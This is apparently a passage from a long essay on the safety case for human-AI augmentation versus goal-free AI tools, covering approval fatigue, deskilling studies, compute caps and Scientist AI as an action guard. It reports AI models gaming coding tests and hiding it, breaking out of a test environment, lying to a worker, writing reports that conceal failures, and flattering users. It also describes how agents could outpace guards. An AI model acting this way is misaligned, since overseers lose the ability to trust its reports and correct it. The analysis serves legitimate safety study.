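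People may also learn nothing from a checked proof. Alpöge tried to produce a human-readable version of his, but it passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturns another long-held belief about how hard certain problems are. An internal Claude model discovered the result and Lean has checked it, but its web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Engelbart hoped that tools would help people think better by giving them new concepts. So far, these proofs have given mathematicians new facts to build on but few new concepts, though Alpöge expects others to simplify his argument a great deal.

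### Work that no program can check

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work, which has no such checker. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standards they apply to people, on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. In October the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

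*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

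The researcher on the AES project had to overcome reliance on first attempts. Someone who knew little cryptography could keep asking for a better attack, because each attempt could be judged by its speed against the old one. Telling a model to find the key result in a set of data is less useful, since it may settle on the wrong one. Someone has to recognise the right result, and a model biased towards its own work is a poor substitute for that person.

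Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, came to a similar view after using Fable 5.2. The model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, so its weaknesses have become harder to describe. They are probably also harder to notice, which makes it harder for a person to know when to step in.

Kai Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Epoch's results are consistent with that, but they are changing quickly. Claude's best score rose by 17 points between the October and November reports. Epoch also did not test its researchers working with the models, so its scores show where a person could help but not how much.

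### A combination, or an AI with a person attached

None of these cases amounts to superintelligent capability, which would have to extend to nearly all fields. Models that cannot match one research group's employees at their ordinary work are far from that. In parts of mathematics and cryptography, however, AI systems and the people using them have now solved problems that the best specialists had tried and failed to solve.

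AI supplied almost all of the capability in the two attacks on ciphers. Neither researcher was an expert in the relevant field, and both mainly kept the work going. A model also produced the 3SUM proof, which specialists later improved. In the software project, Claude proved the statements that people had chosen.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a real combination of human and AI ability. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude did not find a proof, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 to at least 67.2 percent. Claude succeeded three months later with Alpöge steering. His guidance may explain the difference, but the models were improving quickly, and his own timeline starts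 with a related result that OpenAI announced in October. Separating these causes would require giving the same model the same problem and the same published work without his guidance, which would be hard to do fairly now that the proof is public.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people with AI can do things that people without it cannot. But their comparison measures human ability less well as the AI does more of the work. A cryptographer with a computer algebra program is more capable, but someone who gets a new attack from an AI by typing three messages of encouragement has about the same capability as the AI, and would lose that capability if the company switched the model off.

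## 2023 onwards: the safety case for keeping people inside the work

A person who only encourages an AI system adds little to its capability, but may still make it safer by noticing when the work goes wrong and stopping it. Since 2023, several proposals have defended augmentation largely on such safety grounds. They all claim that the goals stay human because people steer the work as it happens, and that people catch mistakes early, when they are easy to correct. They also all claim that people keep learning, so they can still judge the systems as the systems improve.

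Frequent checks can help catch mistakes. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of spotting a flaw in a single review at the end, ten reviews along the way would raise that chance to 97 percent, assuming each review is independent. But a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise the flaw, or who has stopped reading closely, will miss it all ten times.

### The person as the only one steering

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) aimed to speed up alignment research without building AI agents to do it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The plan relied on "base" language models, which have learned only to predict how a text continues. A base model has no goal for the text, and it wanders off topic, makes things up and continues differently each time. Companies train out these behaviours when they turn a base model into an assistant, but *Cyborgism* proposed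 keeping the variety and having a person direct the model.

Its main example was Loom, an interface that janus built for GPT-3, which shows a text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations of a paragraph, picks one, perhaps changes a word, then asks for several continuations of that. The rejected branches stay in the tree in case the user wants to go back. Janus usually asked for a handful of continuations, sometimes for more than 100, and rarely let the model write more than a paragraph before choosing again. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300.

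Janus wrote very little of this text and steered it mainly by selection, which was Ashby's definition of intelligence. Choosing each paragraph from four continuations supplies two bits of information. At four paragraphs a page, a 300-page branch takes 1,200 choices, or 2,400 bits. A text that long has about 900,000 letters, each carrying roughly one bit, so the person would supply about a quarter of one percent of the information. Janus found this was enough to control any feature of the text, but only a few at a time, while the model decided the rest.

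The safety argument is that only the person's preferences coordinate the work. Someone who adds an agent to a project also adds the agent's preferences, which they cannot see. *Cyborgism* warned almost as strongly against systems that only answer questions. To answer a hard question well, a system must stick to the point, break the problem into parts and keep track of them, and an agent needs the same abilities. Scientist AI, a later proposal, assumes instead that a system can answer questions well without having goals.

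One reader commented that the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person is still in control. Another answered that finding this out was the whole point. A third expected the combination of person and model to develop goals that neither had before. A fourth pointed out that the model also influences the text's direction within each continuation. If all four continuations lean the same way, the text will go that way whichever one the person chooses.

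The post gives a reason why such a tool might not stay a tool. A better shape and finer sights make a missile more accurate only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind. A computer that corrects the missile's course in flight removes that limit by taking over some of the aiming. Loom users would be similarly tempted to hand over some of their choices. Every session records hundreds of these choices, and a developer could train a model on them to choose in the person's place.

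Evidence that the method speeds up research is thin. Janus said that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment, though long practice had taught them how such models behave. One commenter doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50 percent, because the person would remain the bottleneck. Another noted that the same bottleneck limits how much damage a badly behaved combination of person and model can do. The plan also depended on models without goals, but leading developers now train theirs with a great deal of reinforcement learning. This may give a model goals that influence the work even when a person guides it step by step.

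### Doing AI research together

Weston and Foerster, who both worked at Meta, wrote *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) in response to the goal of AI that improves itself without people. They accept more capable AI partners, but would train them specifically to do AI research with people, which they call co-improvement. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean abilities beyond today's that people would gain with AI's help.

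Developers made models good at programming by writing tests for it and training on suitable data, and Weston and Foerster want the same effort for research collaboration. People and AI would choose problems together, write benchmarks, design and run experiments, and work out why a method failed. For example, the AI might sort 10,000 wrong answers into types, and the researchers might notice that one rare type matters more than all the others. People and AI would also develop safety methods and the values that systems should follow.

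Weston and Foerster expect joint research by people and AI to be faster than AI self-improvement because the two are good at different things. They also think it would be safer, because an AI left to "solve AI" alone might settle on a version of the goal that ignores human needs, while people who take part in every step can redirect it. They hope joint research will also solve safety problems directly, for instance by producing systems good enough at machine learning theory to make AI provably safe.

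The strongest objection to this safety case follows from the paper's own predictions. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at every task by a large margin, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. People would then have helped build the kind of system the paper warns about. Weston and Foerster reply that people would have had more opportunities to guide it along the way.

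The value of those opportunities depends on timing. If joint work would take five years to show how to make a self-improving system safe, but only three to make one possible, collaboration would bring the danger forward. The researchers would then have to stop for two years, and the paper proposes no rule for when to stop. The paper also expresses the hope that people will always be a necessary part of decisions. Once AI is better at everything, people will be necessary only if laws or customs require their involvement.

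The argument about speed has also weakened. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster could say that AI was not mature enough to improve itself fully. Within a year, models were finding important proofs in mathematics and computer science with little or no expert guidance. AI research is harder to check than a proof, so people may contribute to it for longer.

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about ordinary agents, arguing that people can correct invented facts, explain vague instructions and take responsibility for the result. Making someone responsible may not protect the people affected, however. Naming a responsible doctor, for example, makes it easier to assign blame, but it protects patients only if the doctor could have noticed the mistake. Zou and colleagues also admit that evaluations often ignore the burden on the people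 involved, and sometimes replace them with simulated users who are less varied than real ones.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) bases its argument on what can go wrong when no person is involved. An attacker might hijack an agent, make it send out confidential files, and use their contents to ruin the owner's reputation or finances and to find further victims. Requiring a person to approve each transfer could stop this at the first file, provided that person could see what the agent was sending and where.

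Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, object that developers usually train AI systems as if the world were fixed, when people change their behaviour once a system is in use. For example, a shop's pricing system might learn from past sales that discounts bring in customers, but customers might then start waiting for the discounts. Trivedi and colleagues want designers to treat this mutual dependence between people and AI as fundamental and to build human agency into the structure of their systems.

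### Agents that show their steps

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, propose "white-box agents" that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate products. Their main concern is that AI research aims too much at replacing workers, but the design also bears on safety, because people can't redirect work they can't see. If an agent planning a drug trial shows that it expects 5 percent of patients to drop out, a doctor who expects 20 percent can correct it at once. To finish with 1,000 patients, the trial would have to enrol 1,250 instead of 1,053, which changes the budget and the choice of hospitals.

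Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs with no readable source code. Programmers could run these programs but not revise them, so the agents would replace them. They think most professions are in roughly that position. Software has public, change-by-change records of how programs developed. Law and medicine have many finished documents but few records of the steps that led to them, so models trained on them learn the result without the process.

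They also want agents to be fast enough for a real exchange. They write that talking to someone who left the room for 20 minutes after every question would be closer to delegation than conversation. A user who thinks for two minutes before each reply could correct an agent about 29 times an hour if it answered in five seconds, but fewer than three times if it took 20 minutes.

In *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*, Wang and Lu (2025) similarly propose making the structure of a whole project visible as an explicit plan that people can inspect and the system can reorganise as the work changes.

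The records needed to train an agent to show its steps would also train it to do the work alone. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies already collect such records mostly for automation, and cite Meta's study of its own employees as an example. Developers could use the same data to build either partners or replacements for people.

The steps an agent shows may also differ from what it did. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. People may make little use of visible steps anyway, even in software, which Unger and Narayanan hold up as the model. Experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

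Constant human involvement may not be efficient either. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found it most efficient to group tasks together and involve people only at the start and end. At the initiative's annual conference, Renee Gosline presented research in which well-placed friction improved results. The two findings are compatible if a few carefully chosen pauses provide most of the benefit, but people would then work much less closely with the AI than they do in Loom.

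### Approval as a formality

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users who get many such requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities people need to do it well.

Reviewing an agent's requests gives people little reason to stay alert. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time, and their record looks almost the same as a careful reviewer's. Safer agents make this worse, because the reviewer sees harmful requests even less often.

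The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled doctors despite their training in AI literacy. In experiments with medical images, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

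Doctors using AI can nonetheless do very well overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, doctors reading mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two doctors read each image without it. AI support also cut the doctors' reading work by 44 percent. The trial had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it cannot show how much the doctors added.

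Careless approval could also affect later models, because developers train AI partly on what users accept. If tired reviewers approve 95 percent of plans that come with a short, confident summary, but only 80 percent of plans that list their risks, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries even when the plans behind them are no better. Mitchell and colleagues present this effect as a risk and have not measured it.

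The many proposed remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, or having them look at a whole batch of related changes instead of dozens of separate requests. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks, and make sure that whoever approves an action does not profit from it. They could also plant known errors. A reviewer who catches only 12 of 20 planted errors would probably miss about four in ten real ones of the same kind, which employers could not have learned from the record of approvals.

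These measures have drawbacks. People may dislike systems that make them think harder, close monitoring of reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and every pause makes an agent without a reviewer more attractive. Most of the measures come from research on other kinds of automation, so they still need to be tested on people who oversee agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences will not produce it if the reviewers who supply them are worn out.

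### Colonoscopy as a test of lost skill

Gulf Times' *Two models for agentic AI* argues that people learn by making decisions and thinking about the results, even when a machine supplies the advice. If so, people who stay inside the work should keep their skills. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation leaves operators least practised in the rare situations where they must take over.

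Colonoscopy offers a direct test of whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Doctors search the bowel for growths that may become cancer, AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and clinics can count how often doctors find growths with the AI switched off. A 2025 Polish study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign that needs confirmation. The study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall.

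In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
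|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, 19 doctors (Sánchez) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, 7 less experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unaided skill in either group. But the trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. AI had not improved their results, so they may have had little reason to depend on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, one only 14.

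AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Even if the loss of skill in Poland is real, patients may be better off with AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If AI added 14 points whenever it was on, and routine use lowered doctors' detection rate by 6 points whenever it was off, patients would gain overall if doctors used it in more than about 30 percent of procedures. These figures come from different groups of doctors, so the threshold is rough. A hospital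 could reasonably accept such a loss of skill, but it would be much harder to accept in people who are supposed to catch the mistakes of a system more capable than themselves.

### Amplifying or delegating

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) offer a way to measure both problems together. They distinguish amplification, in which there is synergy and the person's own ability does not decline, from delegation, in which the AI takes over the reasoning and the person's ability may decline.

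Let *Qₕ* be the person's score alone, *Qₐ* the AI's and *Qₕₐ* the score of the two together. The amplification index is

(*Qₕₐ* − max(*Qₕ*, *Qₐ*)) / max(*Qₕ*, *Qₐ*),

which is positive only if there is synergy. The dependency ratio is *D* = *Qₐ*/*Qₕₐ*, and a "human reliance index" is simply 1 − *D*. The drift rate measures how fast unaided ability changes between two tests without AI:

(*Qₕ*(*t*₂) − *Qₕ*(*t*₁)) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

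In their example, an engineer finds the cause of a fault 70 percent of the time, an AI 80 percent and the two together 92 percent. The amplification index is 0.12/0.80, or 0.15, and the dependency ratio is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87, which they classify as AI-dominated.

Whenever the AI is better than the person, the dependency ratio (*D*) adds no information to the amplification index, which equals 1/*D* − 1. The ratio also does not show who did the thinking. A person who would score 80 percent alone and ignores an AI that also scores 80 percent still has a dependency ratio of 1. The drift rate is more useful because measuring it requires testing people without AI, as the colonoscopy studies did, which could reveal a loss of skill that good joint results would hide.

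Di Santi and Florida also simulated 1,000 people with six skills each. The simulated people learned almost 50 times faster from tasks they did alone than from tasks they did with AI, and using AI could erode their skills. In one set of runs, people who always used AI matched the AI's score but kept very little skill. Those who never used it kept the most skill but scored 26.5 percent below the AI. Those who used it half the time scored 2.8 percent below the AI, and the gap was still 2.1 percent when the researchers removed skill erosion.

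None of 2,640 further combinations of settings produced synergy. That was inevitable, because the simulation assumed that whenever a person used AI, the result was as good as the AI's and no better. Di Santi and Florida then changed the rule for assisted work to

*Qₐ* + *αQₕQₐ*,

where *α* sets how much a person's ability adds. The combination then beat both the person and the AI in 556 of 1,215 runs, but in none of the runs in which the AI's reliability was 0.9.

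These runs cannot show whether real people add anything, because the formula assumes that assisted work beats the AI's score, however good the AI is. The failure at 0.9 probably arose because scores cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain to 11 percent, and because people did some of the tasks worse on their own. The simulation does show that preserving people's skills improves the result only if the work lets them use those skills.

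### Whose goals they are

The claim that goals stay human assumes that the AI does not change them. A close partner has more opportunity to do so than a tool consulted occasionally. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that flattering models endorse users' actions more often than other people would, and that users prefer these models and trust them more. They also cite Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations with Claude. In some of these, users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality, and the users rated such conversations favourably.

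A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that their goals are still their own. Developers who train on user satisfaction may strengthen a system's influence on those goals without intending to manipulate anyone, much as YouTube's recommender learned to change what viewers watched.

Some of the earliest Loom users noticed something similar. In the comments on *Cyborgism*, one described losing any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned that a model will continue a gloomy line of thought for as long as the user does. Janus had felt this merging too, and had designed interfaces to encourage it. Janus also found that when several continuations appeared side by side, each one affected them less, because it was plainly only one of many the model could have written.

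Showing alternatives is a sensible protection, but it helps only if they really differ. A white-box agent could likewise show alternative plans. People could also write down what they want before a project starts and compare that with what they want at the end. A change would give them a reason to ask where the new goal came from, though it would not prove manipulation, since people should revise their goals when they learn something.

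### Power in few hands

Keeping goals human is reassuring only if the people involved have acceptable goals. Vinge worried in 1993 that augmentation would create an elite, and a commenter on *Cyborgism* put the concern more bluntly, writing that people with unlimited power "tend to go kind of crazy".

If AI multiplies each person's output by 50, 200 people with sole access can match 10,000 rivals, but if the rivals have it too, the 200 are still outnumbered 50 to 1.

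In *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, Cohen (2026) argues that such a gap is already opening. He describes a "technical clergy" that builds the most advanced systems, gets privileged access to them and decides which abilities everyone else may use. He would prefer AI to amplify people in general. Cohen runs a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in wide access, but the gap exists. The model that found the faster 3SUM algorithm was available only inside Anthropic.

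The proposals for augmentation disagree about how widely to share the tools. *Cyborgism* warns that its tools could also help people who build dangerous agents, and suggests keeping them within the alignment community, if necessary by restricting access. That would deliberately limit the strongest form of augmentation to a small group. Weston and Foerster favour open publication, with limits where misuse is a serious risk. Openness spreads the power more widely, but it also gives everyone the means to turn a research partner into an agent that works alone.

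One advantage of augmentation over agents is that a group that depends on people to do its work also needs their consent, and they can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. This protection weakens as each person becomes able to do more, because a plan that once required 10,000 willing people may then require only 200.

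## 2025 onwards: the safety case for stopping at separate tools

Augmentation's safeguard is that people take part in the work. Supporters of separate tools rely instead on nothing happening until a person acts on the machine's output. Two proposals since 2025 are attempts to turn Karnofsky's old idea into something that governments could enforce and developers could build. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants legal limits on which abilities one AI system may combine, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that has no goals.

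### Two properties out of three

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, breaks AGI down into autonomy (acting independently), generality (working across many subjects) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). He argues that the danger comes from combining all three in one system, at or above the level of the best humans, and he wants governments to prevent developers from building such systems. Developers could still build systems with one or two of the properties, though those with two would need careful management.

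| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under Aguirre's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Powerful model that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed with strict management |
| The same model as an unsupervised agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Banned once it matches the best humans |

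The first three examples come from Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future*. The last two rows show the main difficulty with using his test to reach superintelligent capability safely. A system far above the best humans in nearly all fields must be general and highly capable, so the only property it can lack is autonomy. Autonomy is the easiest of the three to add, because it depends mostly on how people deploy a model.

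Aguirre therefore also asks that people be closely involved in what a tool does and keep the key decisions for themselves. If the tool has some autonomy, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, and he wants each guarantee stated as a number and justified. The number matters because small risks add up. If a system exceeds its permitted limits once every 10,000 days on average, 1,000 copies running all year will do so about 36 times.

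He hopes for mathematical proof of the strongest guarantees, such as that a person can always shut the system down. Proof software has improved greatly since he wrote, but it still proves only what someone has stated formally. It is easy to state that the program stops when it receives a shutdown signal, but hard to state that it never persuades anyone to withhold the signal.

Aguirre thinks tools could deliver almost everything people want from AGI. He argues that medical research already has biologists and chemists, so it needs better instruments for them more than a million digital geniuses. He admits that cures would come later and considers this a real drawback, but says almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits of AGI if humanity waited until it was safe.

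That leaves out the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent all of these deaths and tools would prevent none. Over a ten-year wait, 600 million people would die whom AGI would have saved, or 7.5 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 7.5 percentage points. If AGI would save only 6 million more people a year than tools would, the threshold falls to 0.75 points. Aguirre's case for waiting therefore depends on how much good tools can do as well as on how dangerous AGI is.

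### Caps on computing power

Regulators can count the calculations an AI model uses, but they can't directly measure how general it is. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and another of 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The training cap is meant to limit how capable a model becomes, and the running cap is meant to limit how fast it can work. A computer running at the second cap would take about 116 days to do 10²⁷ operations.

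Enforcing the caps would first require developers to report their computing in a standard way. AI chips could then enforce the limits through built-in security features, like those in phones. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments would have few places to inspect. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave a property out.

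The caps also apply to tools. A model that only answered questions would be illegal if its training took 2 × 10²⁷ operations, however its owner used it. Aguirre accepts this. The general systems he has in mind are human-level, not superhuman, and he judged tools "probably manageable" only while they stayed close in power to the best systems of early 2025. By late 2026, AI systems were well past that level in mathematics and cryptography.

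A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁷ operations achieves what would once have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸. The authorities would have to keep lowering the cap, each time banning training runs that were legal the year before. Lower caps would affect specialised systems less. Aguirre points out that many of the most capable ones, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, use far less computing than general models.

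### A scientist with nothing to gain

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Its two parts are a world model, which proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

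The system does not commit to the theory that looks best. For data *D* and possible theories *T*, the probability of an answer is

*P*(answer | *D*) = Σ *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(answer | *T*),

which means that every theory votes and the better supported ones count for more. Suppose a company asks whether a new pill will damage patients' livers. One theory, with a probability of 95 percent, puts the risk at 0.1 percent. Another, with a probability of 5 percent, puts it at 40 percent. A system that trusted only the leading theory would report 0.1 percent. Scientist AI would report 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 40, or about 2.1 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the theory that is probably wrong.

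No computer can list every theory, so a neural network would be trained to approximate the probabilities that follow from the theories and the data. The world model could generate extra training examples for which the theories imply an answer. Scientist AI would treat human writing as evidence of what people wrote, which may not be true. If a thousand web pages recommend a diet for diabetes, an ordinary language model learns that people say the diet works. Scientist AI would have to explain why they say so, and one possible explanation is that they sell the diet.

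The argument is that such a system should not deceive anyone because its training would not reward deception. A chatbot trained on users' approval can score better by flattering them, whereas Scientist AI would get no credit for anything that happens after someone reads its answer. Once the data and the starting assumptions about theories are fixed, each question also has a single correct probability, so if the system shifted its answer away from that number to influence the reader, training would correct it.

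The weak point is that the network only approximates the right answers. Training can correct errors only where someone or something can detect them, and people most want a superhuman system for questions whose answers nobody can check. Its errors on those questions might be random, or they might be biased in one direction. A network that has to predict what liars will say must also contain some model of how to lie. The design creates no incentive for that model to determine the network's own answers, but developers would have to confirm in a trained system that it doesn't.

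A separate problem is that forecasts can change what people do. For example, a bank might fail because depositors read that it will. One remedy is to ask the forecasting tool what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes any benefit from wording the answer to influence people, but depositors will see the forecast, so the tool's owner still has to work out what publishing it would do.

### The tool as a guard

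Companies are unlikely to give up agents, and Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to make them safer. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm. If the estimate is above a limit, software blocks the action. With a limit of 1 percent, the software would block an agent from starting to give patients the pill, because the estimated risk is 2.1 percent. A guard that relied only on the leading theory would have allowed this.

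Unlike a human approver, a machine guard can check every action without getting tired. But it would have to be very accurate. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful, and the guard catches 99 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking one harmless action in 1,000. It would block about 1,010 actions a day, only ten of them harmful, and miss a harmful one about every ten days. People reviewing the blocked actions would soon be approving them out of habit. It would be safer to make the blocks final, though the company would then lose one in 1,000 harmless actions.

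The guard must also understand the consequences of an action about as well as the agent does. If the agent is much more capable, it may find a plan whose harm the guard can't foresee, and an agent that tries plans until one passes will find the guard's mistakes faster than random attempts would reveal them. So the guard has to keep up with the best agents, with far less funding. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, but that year's paper proposed a research plan and reported no trained system. Much of the safety case for Scientist AI is therefore an argument about its design, without the records of actual behavior that exist for the companies' agents.

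### Whether effectiveness brings its own drive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the assumption that developers can choose to make a tool. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. In their view, training keeps whatever works, and long, hard tasks reward systems for getting round obstacles, so systems become more driven as they become more effective, whatever their makers wanted.

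They give several examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values or by altering the tests. Users reported that it also hid what it had done in other files, although neither the users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. When a worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. They compare such systems to a screwdriver that can plan its way out of the toolbox, which they say is no longer just a tool.

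These cases are good evidence about systems that developers train or instruct to finish tasks, because in each one the unwanted behaviour helped finish the task. They are much weaker evidence about a system trained only to give accurate probabilities, because this kind of cheating would gain it nothing. The coding model got credit when the tests passed, whereas Scientist AI would get credit for accurately estimating how likely they were to pass.

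Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that answering hard questions accurately is also an achievement. To predict whether a protein will bind to a cell, a system may have to decide which calculation to run next and abandon unproductive ones. Training for accuracy would strengthen the parts of the network that do this well, and the result might resemble persistence. As in Yudkowsky's dispute with Karnofsky about search, a system that can only change its own calculations has few ways to act on such a drive. It could still act through its answers, so the argument about deception must also hold.

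Experiments could settle part of this. Developers could train two networks of the same size, one to complete tasks and one to predict how tasks turn out, and then give both a chance to gain more computing time or avoid being switched off. If the predictor took the chance as often as the other network, that would be strong evidence against Bengio's approach. If it never did, that would support the approach, but only up to the level of ability tested.

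They also argue that companies want agents because customers do. That demand affects what companies will build, which a law could change, but not whether a safe tool is possible.

### A loop around the oracle

Even a perfect tool can become part of an agent. Tallinn had pointed out in 2011 that a short main loop would be enough, and such a loop could be built around Scientist AI. A program lists 50 possible next actions and queries Scientist AI for the probability that each will lead to a certain goal. It carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the data and repeats the process. Twenty steps take 1,000 queries. The combined system pursues the goal for as long as someone leaves it running, although no part of it has a goal of its own.

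Unlike the agents Yudkowsky and Soares fear, an agent of this kind has whatever goal its builder typed. The danger then comes from careless or malicious people, which may be easier to manage than a machine with hidden aims. But a goal typed in good faith can still be disastrous if the loop pursues it literally, as Ashby's three conditions for a good society would have been.

The owner of the tool could keep the model on its own computers, sell only the answers, and refuse service to anyone who seems to be using them in a loop to choose actions. Such use would be hard to detect, because a chemist comparing 50 molecules sends much the same questions as a program choosing among 50 actions. The owner could also attach a harm estimate to every answer and withhold the dangerous ones, which would protect against careless customers and some malicious ones. Neither measure works against someone who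 has a copy of the model, because they can run it without these restrictions.

Tools can be misused even without a loop. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them, and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and unethical. *Engineering the future* warns that a powerful tool could replace the whole team, combining high ability with complete loyalty. Aguirre thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough to prevent this if responsible organisations control the systems and who can use them. Anyone who can download and modify a model can usually remove its safeguards, so he wants strict limits on public release, like those on the details of nuclear and explosive technology. He also expects tools to produce better scams and media that people find hard to stop using. He suggests countering these with laws on impersonating people, labels that show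 where content came from, and AI assistants legally required to put the user's interests first.

Restricting access concentrates power, and it works only if every company holding the model keeps it secure. If ten companies each hold such a model, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of having it stolen, the chance that at least one copy gets out within five years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. So restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous tool, which is valuable if people use the time to prepare defences, but they are unlikely to keep it out of the wrong hands permanently.

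Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger. A chainsaw isn't safe, but it stays where its owner puts it down. The comparison works for a small tool, but for one that could design a weapon on request, the important question is who can use it.

### Where a statute would draw the line

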